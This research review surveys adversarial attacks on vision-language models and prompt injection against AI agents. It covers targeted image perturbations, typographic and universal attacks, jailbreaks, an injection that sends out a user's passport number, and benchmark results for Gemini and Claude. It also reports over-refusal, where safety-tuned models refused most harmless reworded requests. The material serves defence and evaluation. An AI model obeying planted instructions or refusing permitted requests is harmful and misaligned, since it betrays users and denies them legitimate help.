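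Pretrained encoders start out more robust, but their robustness doesn't clearly fall more slowly as the attack budget grows. Malik and colleagues' fully trained LLaVA models allow a fair comparison, because their FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdvXL encoders were all trained at 4/255. The table shows the models' results under the ensemble attack when the budget doubled to 8/255. The first three columns average results on two captioning datasets and TextVQA, and the others average three more question-answering datasets.

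| Encoder | Captioning and text, 4/255 | 8/255 | Share kept | Questions, 4/255 | 8/255 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 21.1 | 11.4 | 54% | 22.0 | 15.2 | 69% |
| Sim-CLIP | 20.4 | 9.0 | 44% | 25.1 | 15.9 | 63% |
| AdvXL-H | 41.4 | 24.7 | 60% | 36.5 | 23.6 | 65% |
| AdvXL-G | 43.3 | 26.8 | 62% | 37.9 | 26.1 | 69% |

When the attack strength rose from 4/255 to 8/255, FARE and AdvXL-G kept the same share of their scores on question answering. On captioning and text reading, the AdvXL encoders kept a somewhat larger share than FARE. The AdvXL encoders scored much higher at 8/255 mostly because they already scored about twice as high at 4/255.

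### Attacks that aim for a chosen sentence

Wang and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence. All attempts against robust encoders failed at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but some succeeded at higher limits. The table gives the success rates and CIDEr scores.

| Model | Success, 8/255 | CIDEr, 8/255 | Success, 16/255 | CIDEr, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 |
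| LLaVA with TeCoA | 0% | 54.5 | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 1.7% | 57.9 | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 1.7% | 103.5 | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA (4/255) | 0% | 91.3 | 20.0% | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA (8/255) | 0% | 94.5 | 3.3% | 37.0 |

A robust base model alone isn't enough against attacks at 16/255. More than half of them succeeded against ΔLLaVA, a poor result for an encoder whose pretraining ended at 8/255, half the attack's budget. Adding adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 lowered the success rate to 3.3%, or 5% if one more success listed in a second table in the paper is counted. This tuning brings only modest gains against attacks that merely spoil the answer, so the best reason to use it is probably its protection against attacks that make the model output a sentence the attacker chose.

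TeCoA's 26.7% looks surprisingly good compared with ΔLLaVA's 55%. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA tends to ignore the image, which would make it harder to steer but also less useful. Its captions were the worst of any robust model at 4/255.

The CIDEr scores partly support them. Captions score almost nothing when an attack succeeds, as the row for ordinary CLIP shows, so nearly all of a model's score at 16/255 comes from the failed attacks. Dividing each model's score by the share of attacks that failed gives an average caption score in those cases of about 41 for ΔLLaVA, 30 for TeCoA and 23 for FARE. TeCoA's captions were therefore worse than ΔLLaVA's even when the attack failed. But 30 is far above the score of about 3 for captions shuffled at random, so TeCoA's captions must have depended on the images to some extent, and some of its resistance is probably real.

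Counting only exact matches also hides attacks that nearly worked. In one example at 8/255, an attack on a picture of a parked motorcycle was meant to make the model tell the user to sell their stocks. LLaVA with FARE instead described "a Sellwood sign" at the side of the road. This counts as a failed attack, although the attacker's text had clearly influenced the answer.

Malik and colleagues got much worse results for FARE, reporting that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded. Their attacks ran for 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. Their FARE encoder also took 336-pixel images, which give an attacker 2.25 times as many pixel values to change as 224-pixel images, and their three target sentences were mostly short. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted the same attacks, with or without adversarial instruction tuning. FARE's 1.7% in the earlier paper is therefore weak evidence of what a more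 persistent attacker could do.

### Misleading words in the picture

Wang and colleagues found that some 16/255 perturbations computed against Δ²LLaVA, one of the most robust models, seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible lettering. This didn't happen with ordinary CLIP. Apparently, the easiest way to change the robust model's answer was to write the desired answer into the image.

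A typographic attack misleads an image model with words in the picture. It can be done with a pen and a sticky note, so it isn't bound by a pixel budget. Adversarial training at a budget of 4/255 does little to teach an encoder to ignore large, clear letters, and a multimodal model has to read letters to answer many legitimate questions. Better protection may require examples that teach the model when to treat words as part of the scene and not as the answer. Wang and colleagues propose training on typographic attacks but leave it for later work.

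A model's ability to read text doesn't by itself determine how vulnerable it is to attacks of this kind. The Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255 reads text much better than LLaVA with TeCoA, yet the attacks at 16/255 succeeded far less often against Δ²LLaVA. It may be possible to make a model resist planted text while preserving its ability to read.

### Attacks computed on other models

Malik and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between LLaVA models with four encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO at 8/255, with the attacked model in the columns and the model used to compute the attack in the rows.

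| Attack computed on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Attacks computed on ordinary CLIP, the obvious choice for most attackers, barely affected any of the robust models. Both routes therefore protect well against an attacker who doesn't know which defence a developer chose. But FARE and AdvXL are public, so the main danger is an attacker who knows which one is in use and computes attacks on it directly.

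Malik and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer readily among CLIP-based models, but attacks on CLIP transfer poorly to FARE. Adversarial images computed on FARE cut ordinary CLIP's score by almost two thirds, while those computed on CLIP cut FARE's by only 3%. A likely reason is that FARE no longer responds to most of the small patterns that mislead CLIP, whereas a pattern strong enough to mislead FARE usually misleads CLIP too.

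FARE is also slightly more vulnerable than the AdvXL encoders to attacks computed on a model from another family. Adversarial images computed on AdvXL-H lower FARE's score by 18%, while those computed on FARE lower the AdvXL encoders' scores by 3–5%.

Another test used a stronger transfer attack at 16/255, computed jointly on five ordinary encoders. GPT-4 judged whether each model's description still named the main object. LLaVA with an AdvXLCLIP encoder was 10–12 points more accurate than with the best of the other robust encoders. The test used only 100 images, so the size of this lead is uncertain.

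In white-box tests, giving LLaVA two encoders made it only slightly more robust than using the weaker encoder alone. Although attacks transfer poorly between encoder families, fooling the weaker encoder was enough. On two captioning datasets and TextVQA, the average score under APGD at 4/255 was 53.6 for AdvXL-G alone, 10.0 for ordinary CLIP alone and 12.7 for the two combined. Combining AdvXL-G with FARE gave 39.9, close to FARE's own 37.4. Some newer multimodal models use several encoders, and their developers would have to make every one robust.

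### One perturbation for every image

Some attackers don't need to compute anything for a particular image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) created universal perturbations, fixed patterns that an attacker can add to any picture. They computed the patterns on as many as 64 public CLIP encoders and tested them on other models. With the strongest pattern at 12/255, nine ordinary CLIP encoders lost an average of 76% of their classification accuracy, and LLaVA lost between 25% and 40% of its score on four captioning and question-answering datasets.

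They then tested three kinds of universal perturbation on FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 2/255. The figures are the average share of clean accuracy lost on eight datasets. The column for ordinary encoders uses the patterns computed on 64 encoders, and the close match in the last row suggests that the other columns use them too.

| Perturbation | Ordinary CLIP encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
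| Small change to every pixel (ℓ∞, 12/255) | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Limited overall size (ℓ2) | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning protected well against a fixed pattern of small changes to every pixel, computed on other models, even at six times the training budget. Such an attack is much weaker than a white-box attack on a single image, so this result doesn't contradict the steep losses at larger budgets. Fine-tuning gave only partial protection against ℓ2 perturbations and none against patches. On CIFAR-10, the patch removed 88.8% of FARE's accuracy, leaving it no more accurate than guessing among the ten classes.

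Some arithmetic shows how training against one kind of change can leave a gap for another. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes each of them by 2/255, the overall size of the perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{2}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.04$$

An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 3.04 could instead change just 1,000 values by 0.096 each, or about 24/255. The overall ℓ2 size is the same, but each change is twelve times as large as the largest used to train the encoder. A patch can make even larger changes, such as turning black pixels white.

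TeCoA resisted the ℓ2 perturbations much better than FARE. FARE's training keeps its features close to those of ordinary CLIP, which might make it easier to attack with perturbations computed on ordinary encoders. But TeCoA also did better than FARE under Wang and colleagues' white-box attacks when both were trained at 2/255 and the attack budget was 4/255, so TeCoA may simply be more robust when the training budget is small.

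Huang and colleagues didn't test an adversarially pretrained encoder. AdvXL's lead over earlier image classifiers under ℓ2 attacks suggests that such an encoder would do better against these attacks. There is no similar reason to expect it to do better against patches, because web-scale training at 4/255 doesn't include large local changes either. Testing one would be easy, because Huang and colleagues have released their perturbations as a public test collection.

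If pretrained encoders also fail, the likely remedy is to train on several kinds of perturbation at once. Huang and colleagues note that researchers hadn't yet explored this for CLIP. It would add compute to both pretraining and fine-tuning, but a developer could try it with much less compute in a short round of fine-tuning.

### Fog, blur and low contrast

Robust encoders can also handle non-adversarial image damage worse than ordinary ones. Malik and colleagues applied 15 common kinds of damage to COCO images, each at five levels of severity. The table shows how much of its captioning score each LLaVA model lost between the mildest and most severe levels.

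| Damage | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 47% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

FARE lost more performance than ordinary CLIP on 13 of the 15 kinds of image damage. Malik and colleagues stress that the pretrained encoders did better than the fine-tuned ones, and they mostly did. But AdvXLCLIP-L lost more than ordinary CLIP on most kinds of damage, and on low-contrast images it lost more than FARE in both question answering and captioning. Its clear advantages over ordinary CLIP were on glass blur, distortion and compression.

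Low contrast may be so harmful because it makes the real content of a picture look like an adversarial perturbation. Reducing contrast pulls every pixel value towards the average. If differences shrink to a twentieth of their size, an edge where brightness changed by 60/255 becomes one of 3/255. An encoder trained against perturbations of up to 4/255 has learned to disregard changes that small. Fog reduces contrast in much the same way.

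For many deployers, bad weather and poor lighting matter more than adversarial attacks. A system that processes photographs from a car or a security camera will receive foggy images every winter, and neither kind of robust encoder is an obvious improvement over ordinary CLIP on these images. Before replacing CLIP, such a deployer should test the new encoder on images taken in these conditions as well as on attacked ones.

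### Attacks on text and sound

Robustness to altered images doesn't extend to a multimodal model's other inputs. A developer who starts with ΔCLIP can protect its text encoder later with the kind of post-hoc fine-tuning Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed, without repeating the pretraining.

LLaVA passes the user's text directly to the language model, and even the models given adversarial instruction tuning were trained on altered images with unaltered instructions. Wang and colleagues name text-based attacks as a limitation of their work. A model that also accepts speech has an audio encoder, which none of this training changes. To defend it, the developer would have to generate adversarial recordings and train on those too.

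## Safety fine-tuning against harmful requests and instructions hidden in images

A multimodal model can read an image correctly and still do the wrong thing with it. A user can photograph a handwritten request that the model should refuse. A web page can display an instruction meant for AI agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account), and an agent working on another task may obey it. Neither attack needs the small pixel changes that robust encoders resist, so a robust encoder that reads text well will pass the request or instruction on to the language model.

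The photographed request is a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get content that the developer has ruled out. The web page is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material the model will read. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, explain that protection against jailbreaks isn't enough, because a model that never writes anything harmful may still forward a user's private emails to a stranger, since forwarding email is a legitimate task.

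Researchers judge a defence by two kinds of error. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model answers, or of injected instructions it follows. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it declines. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate.

### Harmful examples in the training data

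Developers usually add a vision encoder to a language model that has already had safety training, and the further training on images and text weakens its refusals. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 200 unsafe questions and no images. The language model Vicuna answered 9.5% of the questions, while LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna, answered 26.5%. Llama 2 answered 3.0%, and MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama 2, answered 16.5%.

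The training data is part of the cause. Language models wrote much of LLaVA's instruction data, and an automatic classifier flagged 247 of the examples as unsafe. Zong and colleagues removed these examples and retrained the models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA still answered 22.5% of the unsafe questions. The 13-billion-parameter version's rate fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to its language model's 5.5%, but a simple jailbreak still worked on it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the language model. The classifier probably missed some harmful examples. Ordinary examples may also make the model less safe, since nearly all of them train it to follow instructions.

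Filtering the training data did not reduce harmful answers in a later test with images. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a multimodal classifier to remove unsafe image-text pairs from LLaVA's training data. The model trained on the filtered data gave harmful answers to 65.7% of harmful requests, compared with 64.3% for ordinary LLaVA.

These experiments filtered only the data used to teach the joined model to work with images and follow instructions. They didn't test whether filtering the far larger web data used to initially train the encoder and the language model would work better. A model probably learns most of what it knows about harmful subjects from that web data, and removing a few hundred later examples can't erase that knowledge.

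### What VLGuard achieved

Zong and colleagues then tried to restore the refusals with post-hoc fine-tuning. They built VLGuard, the first public safety training set for vision-language models. It has 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful, and covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hate speech. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a response that explains what is wrong. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, one to follow and one to refuse. They used GPT-4 with vision to write these roughly 3,000 instruction-response pairs, along with others for a separate test set of 1,000 images. VLGuard is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a standard test.

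The researchers added 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples to VLGuard and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy with an earlier, text-only safety dataset. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Harmful request | Original LLaVA | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text only, with a simple jailbreak | 78.3 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
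| Harmful text about a harmless image | 87.5 | 85.1 | 0.9 |
| Harmful image | 72.6 | 56.6 | 0.2 |
| Request written inside the image | 90.4 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

VLGuard almost eliminated harmful answers to requests with images. The text-only data taught the model to refuse harmful text but made little difference when a request included an image. A developer therefore can't assume that a language model's refusals will carry over to images. In further tests, a small number of safety examples was enough to make the model refuse plain harmful requests, and more examples mostly helped against jailbreaks.

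Safety fine-tuning also increased over-refusal. Zong and colleagues measured this with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. LLaVA answered 91.2% of them before fine-tuning and 80.8% afterwards, which is still more than Vicuna's 74.0%. Fine-tuned without the 5,000 ordinary examples, LLaVA answered only 41.6%.

The training showed signs of generalising. A LLaVA fine-tuned on 500 VLGuard images, none of them about privacy, still refused every harmful privacy-related image in the test set. However, GPT-4 had written the training and test questions from the same prompt, so they were similar in style.

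### Refusals that depend on wording

Chen and colleagues found that much of the safety learned from VLGuard depends on the style of its questions. Some common words in the training set appear mainly in questions the model should answer, and others appear only in questions it should refuse. If a word occurs in half of the questions to refuse and in none of the others, a model that refuses whenever it sees the word will correctly refuse that half without learning anything about harm. The training loss doesn't distinguish this shortcut from real understanding.

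Chen and colleagues tested for this by rewording the VLGuard test questions to change the cues but keep the meaning. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. NPO and RMU are machine unlearning methods, an alternative to teaching the model to refuse.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | After rewording | Harmless requests refused | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
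| Ordinary LLaVA | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard, after instruction tuning | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| VLGuard, mixed into instruction tuning | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

With post-hoc safety fine-tuning, the model went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering nearly half. It also refused more than 90% of harmless requests that contained a cue for refusal. Adding the safety examples earlier, during instruction tuning, gave much the same result, so the weakness comes from the examples rather than their timing.

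The figures for reworded harmful requests overstate the effect of any single rewording, because an attack counted as successful if any of three versions worked. With only one rewording, the post-hoc model answered 25.3% of the harmful requests. But rewordings that didn't exploit the cues remained ineffective, so the extra attempts can't be the main reason why the attacks succeeded.

The fine-tuned models also did much worse on SPA-VL, a different safety dataset, even before any rewording. The post-hoc model answered 13.6% of harmful requests and refused 60.4% of harmless ones, compared with 46.4% and 14.7% for ordinary LLaVA. VLGuard training therefore makes a model safer on unfamiliar questions, but the model refuses far more harmless requests than it does on VLGuard's own test set.

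### Unlearning instead of refusing

Machine unlearning trains a model to lose an unwanted ability. Chen and colleagues use a loss with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \ell_u(\theta; \mathcal{D}_u) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; \mathcal{D}_r)$$

where 𝒟_u contains harmful examples, 𝒟_r contains ordinary ones that preserve the model's general skills, and γ sets the balance between them. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the first part is

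$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_u}\big[\,\|M_\theta(x) - c\,v\|_2^2\,\big]$$

Here M_θ(x) is the model's internal features at an intermediate layer for a harmful example x, v is a random vector and c sets its length. Training pushes these features towards the random vector, so the later layers get no useful input. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is like the preference training in AdPO, but uses only rejected examples. Neither method trains the model to produce a stock refusal, so particular words cannot become associated with one.

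Unlearned models were much more robust to rewording and lost only a little general ability. RMU lowered accuracy on general questions about photographs from 78.5% to 77.0%.

But the RMU model refused only 5% of the harmful VLGuard requests and gave irrelevant responses to 94%. Irrelevant responses keep harmful information from the user, but a person in distress would get no useful response, and someone whose innocent question the model treated as harmful would get no explanation.

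The evidence for unlearning is also weaker than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues chose the rewordings to exploit cues that models learn from ordinary safety fine-tuning. They also tried an optimised text attack, and RMU limited harmful answers to 2.3%, but they had computed the attack on ordinary LLaVA. An attack designed to defeat unlearning might work much better.

### Perturbed images that elicit toxic text

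Pixel-level robustness matters again when a jailbreak relies on a perturbed image. Zong and colleagues found that such white-box attacks made VLGuard-trained models more harmful, though still less harmful than the original models. Malik and colleagues tested whether robust encoders help without jailbreak-specific training. They optimised images to make toxic replies as likely as possible and paired them with about 1,200 prompts that tend to elicit such replies. Because jailbreak images don't have to look normal, the perturbation budgets went up to 128/255, about half the full range of a pixel value.

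The table shows how many replies an automatic classifier judged toxic in at least one way.

| LLaVA's encoder and training | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary instruction tuning | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, every robust encoder cut toxic replies by more than half, and the adversarially pretrained AdvXLCLIP-L was only slightly better than the fine-tuned encoders. At 128/255, the fine-tuned encoders lost most of their benefit, and LLaVA with FARE gave more toxic replies than LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L still halved the number of toxic replies. Adversarial instruction tuning reduced them slightly further at each budget.

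The attacks probably didn't find the worst perturbations. Toxic replies from the model with ordinary CLIP fell from 573 to 503 when the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255. The larger budget permits every change the smaller one does, so an ideal attack would have drawn at least as many toxic replies. The comparison also lacks a run with unaltered images. Some prompts would probably have drawn toxic replies even then, and a robust encoder can't prevent those. A developer who starts with AdvXLCLIP-L would still need safety training for harmful requests that work without any perturbation, such as those in VLGuard.

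### Adversarial fine-tuning in Gemini

Google DeepMind has used adversarial fine-tuning to defend a commercial model, Gemini 2.5, against prompt injection. Shi and colleagues describe the training and compare the model with Gemini 2.0, using the smaller Flash version of each. Their tests mostly use text, so they are only indirect evidence about images, but they show how well this kind of training works against determined attackers.

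The researchers generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to private information. Automated attackers then searched for planted instructions that made the model leak the information. For each successful attack, the researchers generated a response that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. A separate model filtered out responses that still obeyed the attacker. Google fine-tuned Gemini on the remaining responses and also applied reinforcement learning. This follows the same pattern as pixel-level adversarial training.

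In the main test, an attacker tried to make the model send out a user's passport number through an email tool or a calendar tool. Only the email tool had appeared in the adversarial training. The attacks were adaptive, which here means they were optimised directly against the model under test. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with no defences outside the model.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
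|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average. Beam Search, which produces odd strings of text, almost stopped working, but TAP and Actor Critic, which produce ordinary language, remained dangerous. TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the unfamiliar calendar tool.

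Shi and colleagues also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised on Gemini 2.0, with five tools that were absent from the training. The success rate was 92% against Gemini 2.0 and only 18% against Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with these old attacks and not with adaptive ones.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability probably made the ordinary-language attacks harder to stop, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following planted ones. If so, the training helped more than the table indicates. But the same three attack methods helped produce the training data, so Gemini 2.5 may be weaker against methods not used in its training.

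Unlike most pixel-level adversarial training, this did not noticeably reduce general performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard at its launch. But the training was not enough by itself. With Gemini 2.5, adding a warning to the prompt cut TAP's success with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning held it to 10.8% with Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial fine-tuning, so the warning provided most of the protection in that test.

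### Instructions on a screen

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can encounter planted instructions in screenshots, which makes them more relevant to image attacks. Results for text don't necessarily carry over to this setting. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety. In a coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

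Anthropic published results for several newer models in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The table shows how many test scenarios had at least one successful attack when the models used extended reasoning. Attackers had 200 attempts at each computer-use scenario and ten at each browser scenario.

| Model | Computer use, no added safeguards | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no added safeguards | Browser, with auto mode |
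|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Probes check incoming material for planted instructions, and auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so the columns without added safeguards are the ones to compare with Gemini's results. Those columns measure finished models, so they can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of all later training.

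Opus 5 is a large improvement on Opus 4.8 in both settings. The rates reported for Opus 4.6, 78.6% and 57.1%, equal 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so that test was probably the same size. If the tests are comparable, the number of vulnerable scenarios without safeguards fell from 11 to 1 in about five months. But with only 14 scenarios, one failure would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.2% and 34% if they were a random sample. About 15 of the 200 attempts in the vulnerable scenario succeeded, so the failure was not a fluke.

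The browser results agree with Shi and colleagues that more capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed in 71 scenarios and the less capable Sonnet 5 failed in nine. The attacks reached the models through both screenshots and page text, and the published totals don't separate the two, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for images alone.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted the zero in the last column. That result depends on auto mode. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without similar safeguards should expect a failure rate closer to 11 in 129.

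Anthropic describes its later Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. But in these tests, when a classifier blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 could answer instead. The results are therefore for two models and a classifier combined, and aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 5 alone.

The external benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan and several partners, also allows a rough comparison between developers. It contains 1,130 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. In Anthropic's July tests, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while the others ran through their public services, which may include some. If they do, the comparison understates Opus 5's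 lead. However, the attacks came from an earlier competition and nobody optimised them against Opus 5. A model that does well against old attacks can still do badly against new ones, as Gemini 2.5 did.

Other developers publish less about their models. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connected services. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had no prompt-injection results, although its researchers had published detailed ones for Gemini 2.5 a year earlier. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

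## What each route costs and which deployers can take it

Adversarially pretraining a large encoder takes several hundred times as much computation as a typical round of adversarial fine-tuning. Most deployers don't have to do either, because researchers have released encoders made robust by each method. Their options depend more on which parts of the model they can change and how much testing they can do.

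### Counting the computation

A rough measure of a training run's computation is images × passes per image × patches per image × encoder parameters. Each attack step takes one pass, and the weight update takes another. The last column of the table gives each run's computation as a multiple of FARE's total.

| Training run | Images, counting repeats | Passes per image | Total passes | Patches per image | Computation |
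|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCLIP, stage 1 | 5.12 billion | 3 | 15.4 billion | 64 | 283 |
| ΔCLIP, stage 2 | 512 million | 4 | 2.0 billion | 256 | 151 |
| ΔCLIP, stage 3 | 128 million | 5 | 0.6 billion | 576 | 106 |
| ΔCLIP, total | 5.76 billion | – | 18.0 billion | – | 540 |
| FARE | 2.56 million | 11 | 28 million | 256 | 1 |
| Ordinary CLIP L/14 | 12.8 billion | 1 | 12.8 billion | 256 | 454 |

ΔCLIP needed about 640 times as many passes as FARE. Most of those passes were on small images, which lowers the compute ratio to about 260, but ΔCLIP's encoder also has roughly twice as many parameters, which raises it to about 540. By the same method, FARE used 0.22% of the compute of CLIP's original training, close to the 0.2% that Schlarmann and colleagues report.

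The estimate leaves out the text encoder and ΔCLIP's captioning loss. It treats the work per patch as constant, although part of that work grows with the number of patches. It also counts an attack step as a full training step, although an attack needs no gradients for the weights. The true ratio could easily be a few hundred higher or lower.

It also assumes that the developer already has an ordinary CLIP. Fine-tuning takes little compute mainly because someone else has already done the pretraining. A developer who had to train CLIP and then apply FARE would need about 455 units, not far below ΔCLIP's 540.

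For a developer who is about to pretrain an encoder anyway, the useful comparison is ordinary training on the same schedule. Without attacks, ΔCLIP's three stages would take one pass per image and about 153 units in total, so the attacks multiplied the compute by 3.5. Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data with the same schedule. If that run included an image encoder of the same size, the whole project used about 4.5 times as much compute as an ordinary run.

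### Hardware and shared costs

Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP in about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, which has 256 Google AI chips, for a total of about 43,000 chip-hours. Their strongest adversarial instruction tuning, for the Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255, took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 workstation GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. They reduced the compute needed by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

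The experiments in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* all ran on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Training stopped only after ten epochs without improvement, so AdvFLYP must have gone through its million image–caption pairs at least eleven times, with three passes per image each time. That is more passes than FARE requires, but each one takes about a twentieth as much computation, because AdvFLYP's encoder splits an image into only 49 patches and has less than a third as many parameters as FARE's.

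These figures cover successful runs and leave out the search for good settings. Schlarmann and colleagues tuned FARE's learning rate on a smaller encoder because experiments with the full-size one cost too much. A developer adapting a method to a new model will probably have to pay for several runs.

Publishing an encoder spreads its cost over everyone who uses it. If N developers adopt an encoder that took C chip-hours to train, the average cost to each is

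$$\frac{C}{N} + a$$

where a is what a developer spends on fitting and testing the encoder. ΔCLIP's 43,000 chip-hours come to 4,300 each for ten developers and 43 each for a thousand. A developer who adopts ΔCLIP also has to train a LLaVA around it. The makers of LLaVA-1.5 needed about a day on eight A100s, or some 190 GPU-hours, for the ordinary version. With a few hundred users, each one's share of the pretraining would be smaller than this.

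Developers can share the compute for training FARE in the same way, and its users don't have to retrain LLaVA. Sharing makes the compute for adversarial pretraining manageable, but FARE still needs less. A shared encoder of either kind has a bigger compute advantage over defences that each developer must train separately, such as adversarial instruction tuning.

The two routes need almost the same amount of computation at inference. ΔCLIP's encoder is twice the size of CLIP's, but most of LLaVA's computation happens in the language model. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the larger encoder adds about 4% to the computation needed to process an image and a short question.

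### Cheaper adversarial fine-tuning

Generating the attacks takes most of the compute in adversarial fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) measured this in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuning a Swin transformer on Caltech-256 for 40 epochs on one A100. The one-step runs used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Weights trained | No attack | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
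|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 hours | 3.8 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Final layer only | 0.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 12.0 hours |

Training only the final layer saves little time with a seven-step attack, because every attack step still runs through the whole network. Using a one-step attack instead cuts the passes per image from eight to two, and across five datasets it reduced training time to about a quarter.

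The loss of robustness was small. Under a ten-step PGD attack, Swin models trained on one-step attacks were on average 0.39 points less accurate at 4/255 and 1.39 points less accurate at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was slightly higher. AutoAttack gave similar results on the two datasets where Zhao and Bagchi used it, with average gaps of at most half a point.

One-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist one-step attacks but loses almost all its resistance to multi-step ones. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch this way at 8/255, and it had almost no robustness to PGD. Their fine-tuned models avoided the problem at 4/255 and 8/255. At 16/255, a model with all its weights trained on one-step attacks was 10 points less robust than one trained on seven-step attacks.

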